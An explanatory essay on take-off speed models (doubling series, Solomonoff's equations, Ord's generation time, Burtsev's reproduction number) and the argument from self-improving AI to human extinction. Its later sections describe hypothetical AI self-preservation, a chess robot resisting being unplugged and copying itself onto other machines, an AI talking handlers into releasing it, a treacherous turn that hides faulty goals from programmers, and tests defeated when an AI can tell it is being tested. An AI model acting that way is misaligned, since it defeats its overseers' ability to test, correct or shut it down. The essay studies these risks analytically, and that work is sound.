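Neither Vinge nor Good offered a calculation to support his forecasts. Vinge thought the old rules might disappear "in the blink of an eye", and he cited the novelist Greg Bear, who had pictured the major changes happening in hours. Good gave no timescale for the explosion. The grant-maker Coefficient Giving's *What Should We Learn from Past AI Forecasts?* quotes his 1959 guess that a really useful artificial brain would take 20 years, give or take a factor of 1.5. He thought an explosion would "clearly occur" once a machine was good enough to design a better one, at a cost of perhaps $100 million.

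Change could be sudden even without feedback. Good had argued that the range of human ability is narrow compared with the progress needed to reach it. Sandberg (2009), in *An overview of models of technological singularity*, turns a similar argument of Yudkowsky's into a simple model. In the model, machine intelligence rises by the same amount every year, human intelligence stays constant, and people are bad at noticing differences between minds far below their own. Progress therefore looks flat for decades before the machine seems to leap through the human range.

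Suppose an ordinary adult has 100 units of ability and a great scientist has 103. A machine that starts from nothing and gains 3 units a year needs about 33 years to match the adult and one more to match the scientist. It needs another ten years to get 30 units beyond the scientist. A narrow human range can make the arrival of human-level AI a surprise, but a hard take-off probably requires the machine's progress to speed up.

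### The doubling argument

In a message to the Extropians list on 16 November 1996, *Re: extropians-digest V1 #110*, Yudkowsky argued that computer power would go to infinity four years after the computers doing the research reached human equivalence. He reasoned that computer power doubles every two years. Once computers do the research, it would double every two *subjective* years, meaning two years as the researchers experience them.

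The machines start at human speed and take two years to double their speed. They then do the next two years' work in one year, which doubles their speed again, so the third doubling takes six months. The total is 2 + 1 + 0.5 + 0.25 + … = 4 years. The tenth doubling takes about 34 hours, and the twentieth about two minutes.

After three of those four years, the machines are only four times as fast as at the start, and people have had plenty of time to study them. The same arithmetic gives a hard take-off if the machines already think a hundred times faster than people when they take over the research. The first doubling then takes a week, and the whole series takes about two weeks.

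Two days after this message, *Sites: Staring Into The Singularity* (Yudkowsky, 1996) announced a web essay, describing it mainly as an attempt to emphasize how incomprehensible smarter beings would be. The May 2001 version, *Staring into the Singularity 1.2.5*, opens with the doubling argument and asks "what happens when computer-based AIs are doing the research?"

Yudkowsky had written the original lines in answer to Robin Hanson, who had pointed out that getting smarter might become harder so quickly that smarter beings would take *longer* over each improvement. Yudkowsky replied that "recursive Moore's Law" would outpace any increase in a task's difficulty. That can't be right as stated, because doubling computer power is itself a task that may get harder.

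Hanson answered the next day that computer power is not smartness, and that Yudkowsky needed more argument to show a doubling every two subjective years. Another member of the list defended Yudkowsky on the first point, saying that his argument starts from machines already as intelligent as people and needs only speed after that. Eugene Leitl denied that computer power was still doubling every two years. He thought computers were already in a "saturation zone" and that memory speed was hardly rising.

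*Eliezer S. Yudkowsky and Singularity* (Papworth, 2005) quotes a version of the opening with an extra line, in which speed doubles every two years "of work". This line makes the gap easier to see because it states but does not defend the assumption that two years of progress in chips consist of thinking, which faster thinkers can compress, rather than building factories or waiting for test results.

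Yudkowsky himself later gave a reason for caution in *Sustained Strong Recursion*, part of his debate with Hanson. He guessed that chip engineers' doubling time of eighteen months would become nineteen if they had much older computers on their desks, and seventeen if they had much newer ones. On that estimate, better tools for human engineers don't set off a series of ever-shorter doubling times, because the engineers themselves would have to run on the chips they are improving.

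### Solomonoff's version

Ray Solomonoff, an American who had worked on machine learning since the 1950s, had published a more careful model eleven years before Yudkowsky's message. In *The time scale of artificial intelligence* (Solomonoff, 1985), the researchers become more numerous rather than faster. C is the size of the computer science community, counting people and machines together, with the human community as 1. X is the computing power that a dollar buys, and R is the rate of spending on machine researchers. Then

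dC/dt = RX and d(ln X)/dt = AC.

Money buys new researchers at the going price of computing, and the price falls faster when there are more researchers to work on it. Solomonoff set A so that a community of fixed size would double X every four years. Combining the equations gives

dC/dt = A(C² − 1)/2 + R.

Once C is large, its growth rate is proportional to its square, so it reaches infinity in a finite time. Solomonoff calculated that this would take 4.62 years with R = 1, which is enough money to match the human community in a year at starting prices. It would take 11.11 years with R = 0.1 and 21.51 years with R = 0.01. Solving the equation exactly shortens each time by about a tenth of a year. A project with a hundredth of the money takes less than five times as long because most of the growth comes from falling prices.

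He thought hardware equal to one brain cost about ten million dollars in 1985. Ten thousand such machines would have cost 100 billion dollars then, but only 100 million after forty years of falling prices. Spending ten million dollars a year from that point gives R = 0.1, which puts his "infinity point" about 11 years later.

Solomonoff didn't expect an infinity. He wrote that an infinity in science usually means the equations are breaking down. He was least confident that the price of computing would keep falling, a trend that had depended on a series of radically new technologies, from vacuum tubes to integrated circuits. He instead estimated growth by a factor of at least 100 in those 11 years. Judged by its duration, that is a soft take-off, although he compared its effect on society to receiving a century of inventions, from relativity to the laser, in a single year.

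Ord credits Solomonoff with the series of 2, 1 and 0.5 years. This is a fair simplification, but it leaves out the money.

### Changing one assumption at a time

Small changes to the doubling series alter the result a great deal. If each new generation of chips needs three months of manufacture and testing, however fast the researchers think, then no round can be shorter than three months, even as the thinking time shrinks towards zero. Ten doublings take about 6.5 years, after which the machines double in speed roughly four times a year. Their speed then grows sixteenfold every year but never becomes infinite in a finite time.

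Alternatively, suppose there is no such delay, but each doubling takes 2.5 times as much work as the last. The researchers are only twice as fast as in the previous round, so each round takes 1.25 times as long as the one before.

| Assumption | First four rounds (years) | Ten doublings take | What happens later |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same work each time, no delay | 2, 1, 0.5, 0.25 | 4.0 years | Infinite speed after 4 years |
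| Same work, plus a delay of 0.25 years | 2.25, 1.25, 0.75, 0.5 | 6.5 years | Close to four doublings a year |
| Work grows by 1.5 times | 2, 1.5, 1.1, 0.8 | 7.5 years | Infinite speed after 8 years |
| Work grows by 2 times | 2, 2, 2, 2 | 20 years | One doubling every two years |
| Work grows by 2.5 times | 2, 2.5, 3.1, 3.9 | 66.5 years | Ever longer rounds |

If each doubling needs *w* times the work of the last, each round lasts *w*/2 times as long as the one before. Rounds get shorter only if *w* is less than 2, and together they then take 4/(2 − *w*) years, or 40 years at *w* = 1.9. In effect, Hanson worried in 1996 that *w* might be above 2, and Yudkowsky assumed in his reply that it was 1.

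The same condition applies when the gains come from better software instead of faster chips. Economists describe it using the returns to research, *r*, which is the number of times the quality of AI software doubles for each doubling of cumulative research effort. If every doubling of quality takes *w* times as much work as the last, cumulative effort also grows by a factor of *w* each time, so *r* equals 1/log₂ *w*. A *w* of 2 gives an *r* of 1, and a *w* of 2.5 gives an *r* of about 0.76. Rounds get shorter if *r* is above 1. Forethought's *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?* estimates that *r* is between 0.4 and 3.6, with a median of 1.2, so rounds could get either shorter or longer.

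### The growth equation

Most models of take-off replace the separate rounds with a smooth curve. The usual equation is

dI/dt = cI^k,

where I is the capability of the AI, c is a constant that sets the pace, and k measures how strongly capability feeds back into its own growth.

If k is below 1, growth is slower than exponential. At k = 0 capability rises in a straight line, and at k = ½ it rises with the square of time. If k is exactly 1, growth is exponential. If k is above 1, the quantity I^(1 − k) falls in a straight line and hits zero at the time

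T = 1 / (c(k − 1)I₀^(k − 1)),

where I₀ is the capability at the start. At that moment I itself is infinite.

The doubling argument has k = 2, because a machine that is twice as capable completes its next doubling in half the time. If the initial growth rate corresponds to a doubling every two years, T is 2.9 years instead of four. The smooth equation gives a shorter time because the researchers benefit from each small gain immediately instead of waiting for a full doubling.

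If AI does all the research and twice the quality gives twice the research labour, k equals 2 − 1/*r*. An *r* of 1.2 gives a k of about 1.17. A process that starts out doubling every two years then reaches infinity after about 17 years, and one that starts out doubling every month gets there in under nine months. A k above 1 therefore doesn't guarantee a hard take-off, nor does a hard take-off require it, since ordinary exponential growth that doubles capability every week multiplies it by a thousand in ten weeks.

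In Kurzweil's basic model, from an appendix to *The Singularity Is Near*, the speed of computation is proportional to the world's knowledge, and knowledge grows at a rate proportional to that speed, so both grow exponentially (k = 1). But his data showed doubling times getting shorter, so he also assumed that the resources people put into computing grow exponentially, independently of knowledge. Sandberg finds it unclear why these resources shouldn't depend on knowledge. With any such feedback, Kurzweil's curve would reach infinity at a finite date too.

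Some economists have ruled out k above 1 because they consider infinite knowledge in finite time impossible. Sandberg thinks this is a poor reason to reject a model. Physicists take the infinities in Newton's theory of gravity as a sign that the theory stops applying near them, not that it is useless elsewhere. He adds that almost any model with increasing returns will produce such an infinity, so finding one isn't impressive in itself. Trust in a model has to come from how well it fits past and present growth.

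### Generation time

The smooth equation leaves out how AI development proceeds. A company trains a model, tests it and puts it to work, and only then can the model help with the next one. Ord calls the time one such cycle takes the *generation time*. In a paper of August 2026, he asks what must happen to the generation time for growth to be *singular*, his term for growth that reaches infinity at a finite date.

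He proves that there are exactly two conditions, which are that the generation times have a finite sum and that the gains add up without limit. If the times have no finite sum, only finitely many generations fit before any given date, and each adds a finite amount. If the sum is finite, infinitely many generations fit, and each gain can be very small as long as the gains don't shrink too fast.

Growth is singular, meaning that capability increases without limit in a finite time, only if the rounds of improvement shorten fast enough for their total length to be finite. Rounds of 1 year, ½, ⅓, ¼ and so on shorten too slowly, so their total grows without limit. Ord considers a system with this schedule whose capability A is multiplied by 2^A in every round. It grows extremely fast but is never singular. If the nth round instead takes 1/n^1.01 years and adds only 1/n to the capability, the growth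 is singular. Yudkowsky's series is singular because each round takes half as long as the one before, but a fixed delay of three months in every round would make the total time infinite.

A third class of growth, between exponential and singular, is faster than any exponential but finite at every date. Smooth models produce it only with a rather special equation, such as dI/dt = I log I. When development goes in rounds that can't become arbitrarily short, it occurs whenever the gain per round grows more than in proportion to capability. Ord considers this class much more likely than singular growth, since he doubts that anyone could bring generation times close to zero.

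Growth can be fast even without a vertical asymptote. If a system starts with a capability of 2 and squares it in each three-month round of self-improvement, its capability after two years would be a number with 78 digits, though a real system would reach some limit first. The lack of an asymptote makes little difference to people who have to respond within those two years. A hard take-off depends on how short each round can get and how much it adds.

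Ord thinks a plausible intelligence explosion would begin at the exponential pace of human research. Growth would speed up as AI took over the work and shortened each loop of improvement, settle into a much faster exponential once the loops could get no shorter, and then level off. The loops he considers take from seconds, for changes to the software around a model, to decades, for a new way of making chips. He doubts that the shortest loops could sustain an explosion alone, because they improve only a small part of the system. He also warns that even a constant tenfold speed-up would produce a decade of progress every year.

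The theorem is hard to dispute because it follows from the definitions, but it is also hard to apply to a process that is under way. If capability grew by 10% in one month, 20% in the next and 30% in the third, an observer might take this for the start of singular growth. If the pattern continued indefinitely, however, capability would grow only as e^(0.05t²), with t in months, which is finite at every t. Whether growth is singular depends on later growth, so measurements over a limited period cannot settle it.

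### The comparison with a chain reaction

In his 2008 chapter *Artificial Intelligence as a Positive and Negative Factor in Global Risk*, Yudkowsky compared self-improvement to the first nuclear reactor. Enrico Fermi's team built it in Chicago in 1942 by stacking layers of graphite and uranium. Each layer slightly raised the multiplication factor, the average number of fissions that each fission causes. While the factor was below 1, every burst of neutrons died away. At 1.0006, the reaction doubled about every two minutes.

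Yudkowsky used the reactor to illustrate how small a difference can separate a process that dies out from one that keeps growing. An AI's builders might make steady, unremarkable progress both before and after crossing the threshold, so slow progress so far is weak evidence that progress will stay slow.

A constant multiplication factor gives exponential growth, and its speed depends on how long each generation lasts. In Fermi's reactor, where the factor was 1.0006, doubling took about 1,155 generations of about a tenth of a second each on average. A splitting nucleus releases most of its neutrons almost at once, but its fragments release a small share, under 1%, seconds later. Without these late neutrons the factor would have been below 1, so the reaction could grow only as they arrived, which gave Fermi's team time to control it. A self-improving AI could likewise be just above the threshold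 and still leave people with months or years, if each round of self-improvement took long enough.

Burtsev (2026) gives a modern version in *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement*. Burtsev calculates a reproduction number by multiplying the boost that better AI gives to research by the share of that boost that survives testing and reaches the next system, then dividing by the rate at which further progress gets harder. The effects of a small improvement grow from one round to the next if this number is above 1 and fade if it is below 1. More money or more researchers can speed up progress without changing the number. Rapid progress therefore does not prove that a company has crossed the threshold, and a company that has crossed it may see nothing unusual for some time.

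Burtsev also finds that delay limits how fast the effects can grow. With a reproduction number R and a delay of τ, the growth rate can't exceed (ln R)/τ, however much research goes on. At R = 1.5 and a delay of six months, the effect of an improvement takes at least ten months to double. With a delay of one month, the minimum is about seven weeks. Nobody has measured the quantities in his model, so it has not yet been much use for prediction, and he presents his numerical scenarios as illustrations.

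Fermi's team was better placed in this respect. They measured the multiplication factor as the stack grew, calculated roughly when it would pass 1, and had neutron-absorbing rods ready to lower it.

### Hard take-off as a planning assumption

In *Creating Friendly AI*, Yudkowsky prepared for a hard take-off without predicting one. He wrote that it was "possible" that AIs would improve enormously past the human level, and very quickly by human standards, and he wanted designers to keep that possibility in mind. He said they should not rely on an AI having limited intelligence or false beliefs, because such methods might work well for a while but would fail in the long term. He also called it "conservative" to assume that people can't constrain an AI by force.

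He meant something different by caution than most forecasters did. A cautious forecaster avoids dramatic claims and expects AI to improve slowly, while a cautious designer asks which assumption would do the least harm if it were wrong. Engineers build a bridge to withstand a storm they don't expect, and on this view a team should build its AI for a hard take-off even if it thinks one unlikely.

Such a plan requires only that a hard take-off be a serious possibility. *How Feasible Is the Rapid Development of Artificial Superintelligence?* draws on research into human expertise and concludes that AI might gain significant real-world capabilities in a relatively brief time, a possibility that "cannot be ruled out". This conclusion is roughly as strong as the plan requires, and it may be enough to justify a precaution even though it would be a weak basis for a forecast.

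Some precautions are worth taking whether the take-off is hard or soft. If a team works out an AI's goals before letting it rewrite itself and the take-off turns out to be soft, the team has probably lost little more than some time. Avoiding reliance on an AI's false beliefs also makes sense in both cases, because a sufficiently capable AI would eventually recognize them as false, even if it took twenty years to become that capable.

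The case for preparing for a hard take-off is weaker when doing so means giving up something that would help in a soft one. A team that expects a single attempt will put its effort into theory and try to get the whole design right in advance. If it has ten years, it might do better to build weak systems, see how their goals go wrong and correct them. Locks and monitoring that would hold a weak AI but not a strong one could also be very useful. Yudkowsky's rule forbids a design whose safety depends on such limits but allows them as an extra layer. However, a small team that expects the limits to fail has little reason to spend time on them.

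Whether it is worth preparing for a hard take-off depends partly on how likely one is. In an invented example, preparation cuts the chance of disaster from 60% to 40% if the take-off is hard, but raises it from 10% to 12% if it is soft, because the team has neglected trial and error. The preparation then does more harm than good unless the chance of a hard take-off is above about 9%. Any real plan with such a trade-off also has a break-even point, and the team can't tell whether the plan would help without some estimate of how likely a hard take-off is.

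Ord suggests that governments might require leading AI companies to report their generation times. If these fell steadily from months to weeks, planners would know they were running out of time to respond, though the fall wouldn't prove that an explosion was coming.

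## The argument from self-improvement to human extinction

A hard take-off is dangerous only if the resulting superintelligence would do irreversible harm. The worst such harm falls under existential risk, which Bostrom defined in *Existential Risks* (2002) as a risk whose bad outcome would "annihilate Earth-originating intelligent life or permanently and drastically curtail its potential".

### Existential risk and the place of AI in it

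Bostrom sorted risks by *scope*, the number of people in danger, and *intensity*, how badly each of them would suffer. He called a harm endurable if people could recover from it or cope with it, and terminal if it killed or permanently crippled them. Of the six categories in his grid, existential risks are the one that is both global and terminal.

| Scope | Endurable | Terminal |
|---|---|---|
| Personal | A stolen car | A fatal car crash |
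| Local | A recession in one country | Genocide |
| Global | Thinning of the ozone layer | Existential risk |

Whether a disaster is existential depends more on its permanence than on the number of deaths. Bostrom counts a world war fought with conventional weapons, and even a Nazi-style empire that lasted a decade, as endurable because humanity could eventually recover. An outcome in which nobody dies could still be existential if it closed off nearly everything people might have achieved.

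Bostrom also counts a physically impossible disaster as an existential risk if people don't yet know it is impossible, because he holds that they must act on their best estimate at the time. Before the first atomic explosion, for example, some people worried that it might ignite the atmosphere, which was later shown to be impossible. By this standard, a badly designed superintelligence was an existential risk in 2002 as long as nobody could rule one out. The standard is easy to meet, so inclusion on his list is not evidence that a risk is highly probable.

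Bostrom divided existential risks into four classes. In a *bang*, a fairly sudden disaster, accidental or deliberate, wipes out intelligent life from Earth. In a *crunch*, humans survive but never develop into posthumans, his word for successors with much greater abilities. In a *shriek*, posthumans arise but realise only a narrow part of what was possible and desirable. In a *whimper*, a posthuman civilisation gradually and irreversibly loses the things people value.

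He listed eleven kinds of bang in rough order of probability and put "badly programmed superintelligence" fourth, after the deliberate misuse of nanotechnology, nuclear war, and the possibility that people live in a computer simulation that gets shut down. An engineered virus came fifth. He offered the order as a basis for discussion and gave no calculation to support it.

AI also appears among the shrieks. A flawed superintelligence might take over and carry out its mistaken goals, or a small group might control the first superintelligence and impose its values on everyone. Bostrom described a "transcending upload", an uploaded human mind that improves itself until it is far ahead of everyone else. If it then stopped others from uploading, the future might reflect one egoist's preferences. Bostrom thought that shrieks had substantial probability and that crunches were much less likely than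 bangs.

Human extinction caused by AI is hard to place in these classes. A machine that killed everyone would itself be intelligent and come from Earth, so Earth-originating intelligent life would not, strictly, have died out. Bostrom still lists the case as a bang. It better fits the second half of his definition, because a solar system full of calculators would realise almost none of intelligent life's potential. Someone who saw a superintelligence as a worthy successor to humanity could accept the account of how people die and still deny that the outcome was an existential disaster.

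Bostrom's subjective opinion was that it would be misguided to put the probability of an existential disaster below 25%, and that the best estimate might be considerably higher. This figure covers every kind of existential disaster, and he gave no separate number for AI. He added that even a probability of about 1% would deserve very serious attention because so much is at stake.

He also warned that fiction may distort people's sense of what is plausible. Humanity suddenly dying out makes a worse film than human heroes fighting off an army of robots, so audiences rarely see it and may find it far-fetched. The AI disaster he had in mind starts with an ordinary request and involves no battle.

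### How a harmless goal could become lethal

In Bostrom's example, someone asks a superintelligence to solve a mathematical problem, and it turns all the matter in the solar system into a giant calculating device, killing the person who asked. He attributed this to the mistake of turning a subgoal, which a system wants only as a means, into a supergoal, which it wants for its own sake. For example, a woman who buys a train ticket to visit her sister loses interest in the journey if her sister turns up at her door. If travelling on that train were her supergoal, she would leave her sister and go to the station anyway.

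Yudkowsky analysed the same disaster in *Creating Friendly AI* and named it the Riemann Hypothesis Catastrophe, after an unproved conjecture about prime numbers. He thought it could happen if the AI had good supergoals but failed to foresee what its plan would do to people, or if its programmers had made proving the conjecture a supergoal, perhaps the only one.

He was not very worried about a failure of foresight. He argued that an AI could make a crude estimate of each plan's effects, such as how many grams of matter it would affect, and think much harder about the big plans. An AI clever enough to rebuild the solar system should also be clever enough to notice that this would kill its users. And if AIs were prone to such mistakes, programmers would see many harmless ones in the laboratory first.

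These safeguards do not help if the supergoal itself is wrong. A mathematician who asks for a proof also wants to be alive to read it, and would not kill six billion people to get it. Programmers who give the AI only the goal of finding a proof leave out these other concerns. Greater intelligence makes the problem worse, because the AI gets better at pursuing the goal it has. In 2001 Yudkowsky thought that only "sheer gibbering stupidity" could lead anyone to build such a blatant case. But he noticed that people who hoped to control AIs kept proposing milder versions. They would take a rule they valued for the sake of something else and make it absolute, believing this would make it safer.

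An AI trying to prove a theorem could have a reason to turn the solar system into computers even after it had found a proof. If it were 99.9999% sure that the proof was correct, it could use more computers to check it again and become 99.99999% sure. The gain is tiny, but if the AI's goals give no weight to people, it has no reason to forgo it. Yudkowsky made this point about a wide range of goals. An AI would prefer to convert all the available matter, even if this added very little, unless its goals depended on how that matter was already arranged.

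He called such subgoals *convergent* because they serve many different supergoals. Greater ability is useful for almost any purpose, and so is survival, or at least the survival of something with the same goals. The exceptions include an AI whose supergoal was to end its own existence, and one that could fulfil its goal once and for all and would then have no reason to survive. The second exception is limited, since an AI that could never be quite certain of success might go on checking forever.

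In 2001 Yudkowsky did not think convergent subgoals were a serious obstacle to Friendly AI. In his view, an AI pursues a subgoal only because it serves the AI's larger goals, so an AI that cares about people would not dismantle them for raw materials just because most other AIs would.

Bostrom (2003), in *Ethical Issues in Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, used paperclips as the example instead of a mathematical problem. He first used them to show that a superintelligence need not have humanlike motives, since its only goal could be something as arbitrary as making as many paperclips as possible. Later in the paper, a well-meaning team makes a big mistake in designing the goal system. The machine would have no reason to stop at any number of paperclips, so it turns first the Earth and then growing portions of space into paperclip factories.

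The example does not explain how a team able to build a superintelligence would come to give it such a silly goal. Bostrom also described errors that are easier to imagine. The builders might make the machine serve only themselves, or the machine might create a world that people today would think they wanted but that permanently lacked something essential to human flourishing.

In *The Basic AI Drives*, the American computer scientist Steve Omohundro (2008) generalized the idea of convergent subgoals, arguing that sufficiently advanced AI systems of any design would have certain "drives", whether or not anyone had planned a seed AI. By "drives" he meant tendencies that will be present unless someone explicitly counteracts them. He presented the argument in a ten-minute talk in Memphis in March 2008, and the transcript, *AGI-08 Talk* (Omohundro, 2009), opens with a chess-playing robot.

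A chess-playing robot can't play once it is switched off, so by its own standards that is a very bad outcome, and it will act to prevent it. More computing power would help it play better, so it will try to break into other machines and copy itself. It has no particular reason to care who gets hurt. Omohundro compared the result to a human sociopath obsessed with chess.

He based this on the economic theory of rational choice. Suppose an agent prefers Memphis to New York, New York to Chicago, and Chicago to Memphis. It will travel in circles and waste its resources, and others can profit from this. An AI that can inspect itself has an incentive to remove such inconsistencies before anyone exploits them. According to the expected utility theorem, an agent without these inconsistencies acts as if it were maximizing the expected value of a *utility function*, which gives each outcome a number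 for how desirable it is. Such an agent will usually protect its utility function from change, because a future version with a different one would do less to achieve its current goals.

The theorem requires an agent to have consistent preferences, but not ambitious goals. A robot could consistently prefer to be off whenever its owner wants it off, and nobody could exploit it for having that preference. The chess robot is dangerous because its goal is open-ended and leaves out everything else people care about. Omohundro allowed that designers can counteract the drives, so the theorem alone cannot show that disaster is likely. The likelihood depends heavily on how hard it is to write down a goal that includes everything important.

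He also named three cases in which an AI might change its own utility function. The function might refer to itself, for example by rating highly a future in which the stored function has the value zero. It might take up so much memory that deleting unused parts was worthwhile. Or the AI might make itself vengeful, and show others this, to deter attacks. He considered the first two unlikely.

In *Self-Modification of Policy and Utility Function in Rational Agents*, Everitt, Filan and colleagues (2016) studied mathematically the claim that a self-improving AI will preserve its goals, and found that it depends on how the agent evaluates the future. An agent that foresees the effects of changing itself, and judges them by its present utility function, will keep its goals. If it instead judges each future by the utility function it will have then, its best choice is to adopt one that assigns every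 outcome the maximum value. An agent that ignores the effects of self-modification may change its goals by accident. A capable AI therefore need not have a design that preserves its goals.

### The argument in five premises

None of these authors set out the whole argument as a list of premises. Put together from their texts, it goes as follows.

1. People can build a seed AI, or some other AI that improves itself up to superintelligence.
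2. Its rise from roughly human level to superintelligence will be fast.
3. It will then have enough power to override everyone else.
4. Unless its makers take great care, its goals will be ones whose pursuit kills people.
5. Nobody will be able to correct those goals in time.

If all five are true, humanity dies out unless the makers of the first such machine get its goals right at the first attempt.

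Good and Vinge both asserted the first premise with confidence, and Yudkowsky thought that a seed AI must be possible if human-level AI is. Bostrom wrote more cautiously that there seemed to be no good ground for giving a negligible probability to superintelligence within the lifetime of some people then alive. Omohundro expected nearly every powerful system to try to improve itself, even if no one had set out to build a seed AI. He thought that barriers would not prevent this, because an AI whose makers denied it access to its own code, or gave it a revulsion against changing itself, might build another program to make the changes.

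On the second premise, the rules in *Creating Friendly AI* require only that a hard take-off be possible, but Yudkowsky also called an extremely rapid take-off "the most likely scenario" there. Bostrom said only that the last stage "may" be very rapid, perhaps taking days rather than years. He reasoned that getting from the technology of 2003 to human-level AI appeared much harder than getting from there to superintelligence. Omohundro's talk does not depend on any view about speed.

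Yudkowsky wrote that the first self-modifying AI beyond the human level would have, at least potentially, nearly absolute physical power over the world. In his scenario, the AI would gain this power through molecular nanotechnology. It would work out how proteins fold and use that knowledge to design proteins that act as tiny machine parts. It would then order custom DNA from one commercial laboratory and have another turn the DNA into proteins, which would take no longer than the laboratories' turnaround time. He added that nanotechnology was probably unnecessary, since an intelligence beyond the human level is an enormous power in itself.

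Bostrom's version of this premise became stronger within a year. In 2002 he wrote only that a superintelligence might annihilate humankind "assuming its enormous intellectual advantage gives it the power to do so". In 2003 he found it plausible that the first superintelligence would be very powerful and "quite possibly" without a rival. He expected it to develop molecular manufacturing and use it to make weapons that could probably disarm a nuclear power safely. He added that even a superintelligence confined to an isolated computer might talk its handlers into releasing it, and cited Yudkowsky's AI Box Experiment of 2002 as preliminary evidence. In these games Yudkowsky played the AI and persuaded another person, by typing alone, to let him out. He did not publish the conversations. The games show that a person can be talked into releasing an imaginary AI, but unlike the handlers of a real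 one, the players risked nothing by doing so.

Doubts about nanotechnology weaken this premise considerably, because most of the physical detail in these texts depends on nanotechnology. Without it, a superintelligence would need factories, money and human helpers, and it would have to acquire them where people could see.

Bostrom, Yudkowsky and Omohundro disagreed most about whether an AI's goals would be wrong by default. Bostrom wrote that they "might" be. In 2001, Yudkowsky thought programmers would almost certainly make errors, but believed that a well-designed AI could recover from them. Omohundro made the strongest claim, that harmful drives *will* appear unless designers counteract them. Yudkowsky had become much more pessimistic by his 2008 chapter on AI and global risk, which argued that an AI need not hate people to kill them, since they are made of atoms it could use for something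 else.

Bostrom gave a general reason for the fifth premise. People normally manage dangers by trial and error, seeing what happens, limiting the damage and learning from it. They cannot do this with existential risks, because nobody is left to learn from the mistake. This is true by definition of the final disaster, but smaller failures may come first, and people can learn from those. The premise therefore requires that such warnings either do not occur or come too late. Yudkowsky treated the premise as a design rule, telling programmers to assume that they had to reach superintelligence without a single unrecoverable error.

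Each premise assumes the earlier ones, so the probability of the conclusion is the product of five conditional probabilities. The product is about 33% if each is 80%, and about 3% if each is 50%. To make extinction more likely than not, the premises would need an average probability of about 87%. Premises qualified with "may", "might" or "quite possibly" do not establish probabilities that high, but they can still support the claim that the danger deserves serious attention, for which Bostrom required a probability of only about 1%.

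### Whether a superintelligence would be good because it was wise

A common objection to the fourth premise is that a mind far wiser than any person would see that killing everyone is wrong. Yudkowsky himself held a version of this view until about 2000. In the 1990s he wrote that people were responsible only for producing something smarter than themselves, not for solving the problems that came after. He reasoned that a superintelligence would find and act on the right answer about what to do if there was one, and that if there was none, nothing really mattered and people had nothing to lose.

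In essays from 2008, he recalled how he came to give up this view. He had begun to work out how to give an AI a morality, at first only as a precaution in case there was no objective answer for it to find. This required him to ask which parts of a mind produce moral behaviour, and that question led him to an entirely different view of motives.

Yudkowsky had set out the new view in *Creating Friendly AI*. Human motives such as resentment, selfishness and compassion depend on complicated machinery in the brain, which evolved over millions of years because it helped our ancestors reproduce. Such machinery will not appear in a program by itself. An AI would therefore neither resent its makers, as robots do in films, nor be kind to them unless something had built those motives into it.

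By 2001 he no longer expected intelligence alone to produce moral wisdom, but he still expected it from minds built to seek it. He thought an AI that *wanted* to be good could use its intelligence to find and correct its programmers' moral errors, and that an ideal one would do the right thing even if all its programmers were mistaken about what that was.

Bostrom agreed that a superintelligence could be better at ethics than people, to the extent that reasoning can answer ethical questions. People might ask it what they would want if they were more intelligent and had thought for a very long time, so that they would not have to spell out every goal in detail. But this works only if its goal is to help. As with Gandhi and the pill, a mind has no reason to replace its top goal if that would make the goal harder to achieve, however well it understands the case for the new one. A superintelligence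 whose top goal is to make paperclips could explain very well why murder is wrong and still keep that goal.

Bostrom admitted that this reasoning may not apply to people, who have many competing desires, often have no identifiable top goal, and sometimes reject what they used to care about most. He therefore recommended giving a superintelligence an explicit top goal. An AI that developed less orderly motives might change its goals as people do, but that is little comfort because the new goals might be no better.

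The objection works only if anyone who fully understands a moral truth is moved to act on it, which philosophers have debated for centuries without agreeing. Even if that is true, the moral truth would also have to favour keeping humans alive. A mind that cared only about total happiness might conclude that some other use of the Earth would produce more of it.

### Whether the builders would notice and repair the fault

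Engineers rarely get complicated machines right on the first attempt, so they usually test them. Yudkowsky's plans included a good deal of testing. In a "wisdom tournament", programmers would give a copy of the AI false information, introduce bugs and biases, or shut down half of its mind, and see whether it still made the right moral decisions. He also suggested a rule that the AI should never hide its actions or thoughts from its programmers.

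Another proposal, the *controlled ascent*, was meant to limit unsupervised self-improvement. In one version, the AI counts the improvements it has made since its programmers last checked on it. Further growth initially has a desirability of +1,000. After 50,000 improvements this drops to −100, so the AI stops pursuing growth and calls the programmers. If the count still reaches 51,000, the desirability falls to −10,000 and the AI suspends itself until they arrive.

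A brake like this works for an AI that largely shares its makers' aims and accepts that it may be mistaken. An AI with the wrong supergoal has reason to see the brake as an obstacle. Yudkowsky acknowledged that an AI whose goals had already failed probably would not care about such rules. The brake would mostly let a sound AI and its programmers guard against later failures.

Tests have a similar weakness, because an AI with a faulty supergoal may not make visible mistakes. A paperclip maker does what its owners want while it has only one factory to run. Its goal conflicts with theirs when it has the power to do something they would hate. If it also understands that they would change its goal if they knew about it, its tendency to preserve its goals gives it a reason to behave well until they can no longer interfere. Later writers called this a *treacherous turn*. Yudkowsky had already advised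 designers in 2001 to assume that an AI could probably hide unfriendly thoughts if it tried.

However, an AI would need considerable skill to deceive its makers for months. It would have to understand what they want, realise that it is being tested, plan far ahead and make no mistakes. An AI that acquired these abilities one at a time would probably try to deceive people before it was any good at it, and they would catch it. That would be a valuable warning, but programmers who removed every AI they caught lying might end up with one that lied too well to be caught.

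Omohundro predicted that if his chess robot misbehaved and someone went to unplug it, the robot would try to stop them. Its goal would give it a reason to resist, but it might well fail if it lacked the necessary abilities. Even if a machine has a terrible goal, its builders can therefore repair it after the fault becomes visible, as long as the machine is still too weak to stop them. In a hard take-off, they might have only an afternoon to do this. If AI improved over ten years, they could have time for many rounds of testing and redesign.

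### The argument without a hard take-off

The rest of the argument is weaker without the second premise. A fast rise explains why one machine would face no serious rival, and why its makers would have no chance to correct it. If the rise takes decades, other AIs of similar ability are likely to exist, and people will have had time to study weaker ones, pass laws and improve their defences. The first and fourth premises do not depend on speed, because a slowly improving AI can still reach superintelligence and its goals can be just as wrong.

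Extra time for testing helps greatly with faults that people know how to look for, but it helps with other faults only if people use it to invent better tests. Suppose each round of testing has an even chance of revealing a faulty goal. After two rounds, 25% of such faults remain hidden, and after twenty only about one in a million does, so the slow route looks almost perfectly safe. Now suppose that none of the tests can detect one fault in ten, perhaps because the AI can tell when it is being tested. Then about 33% remain hidden after two rounds, and the share never falls below 10%, however many rounds are run.

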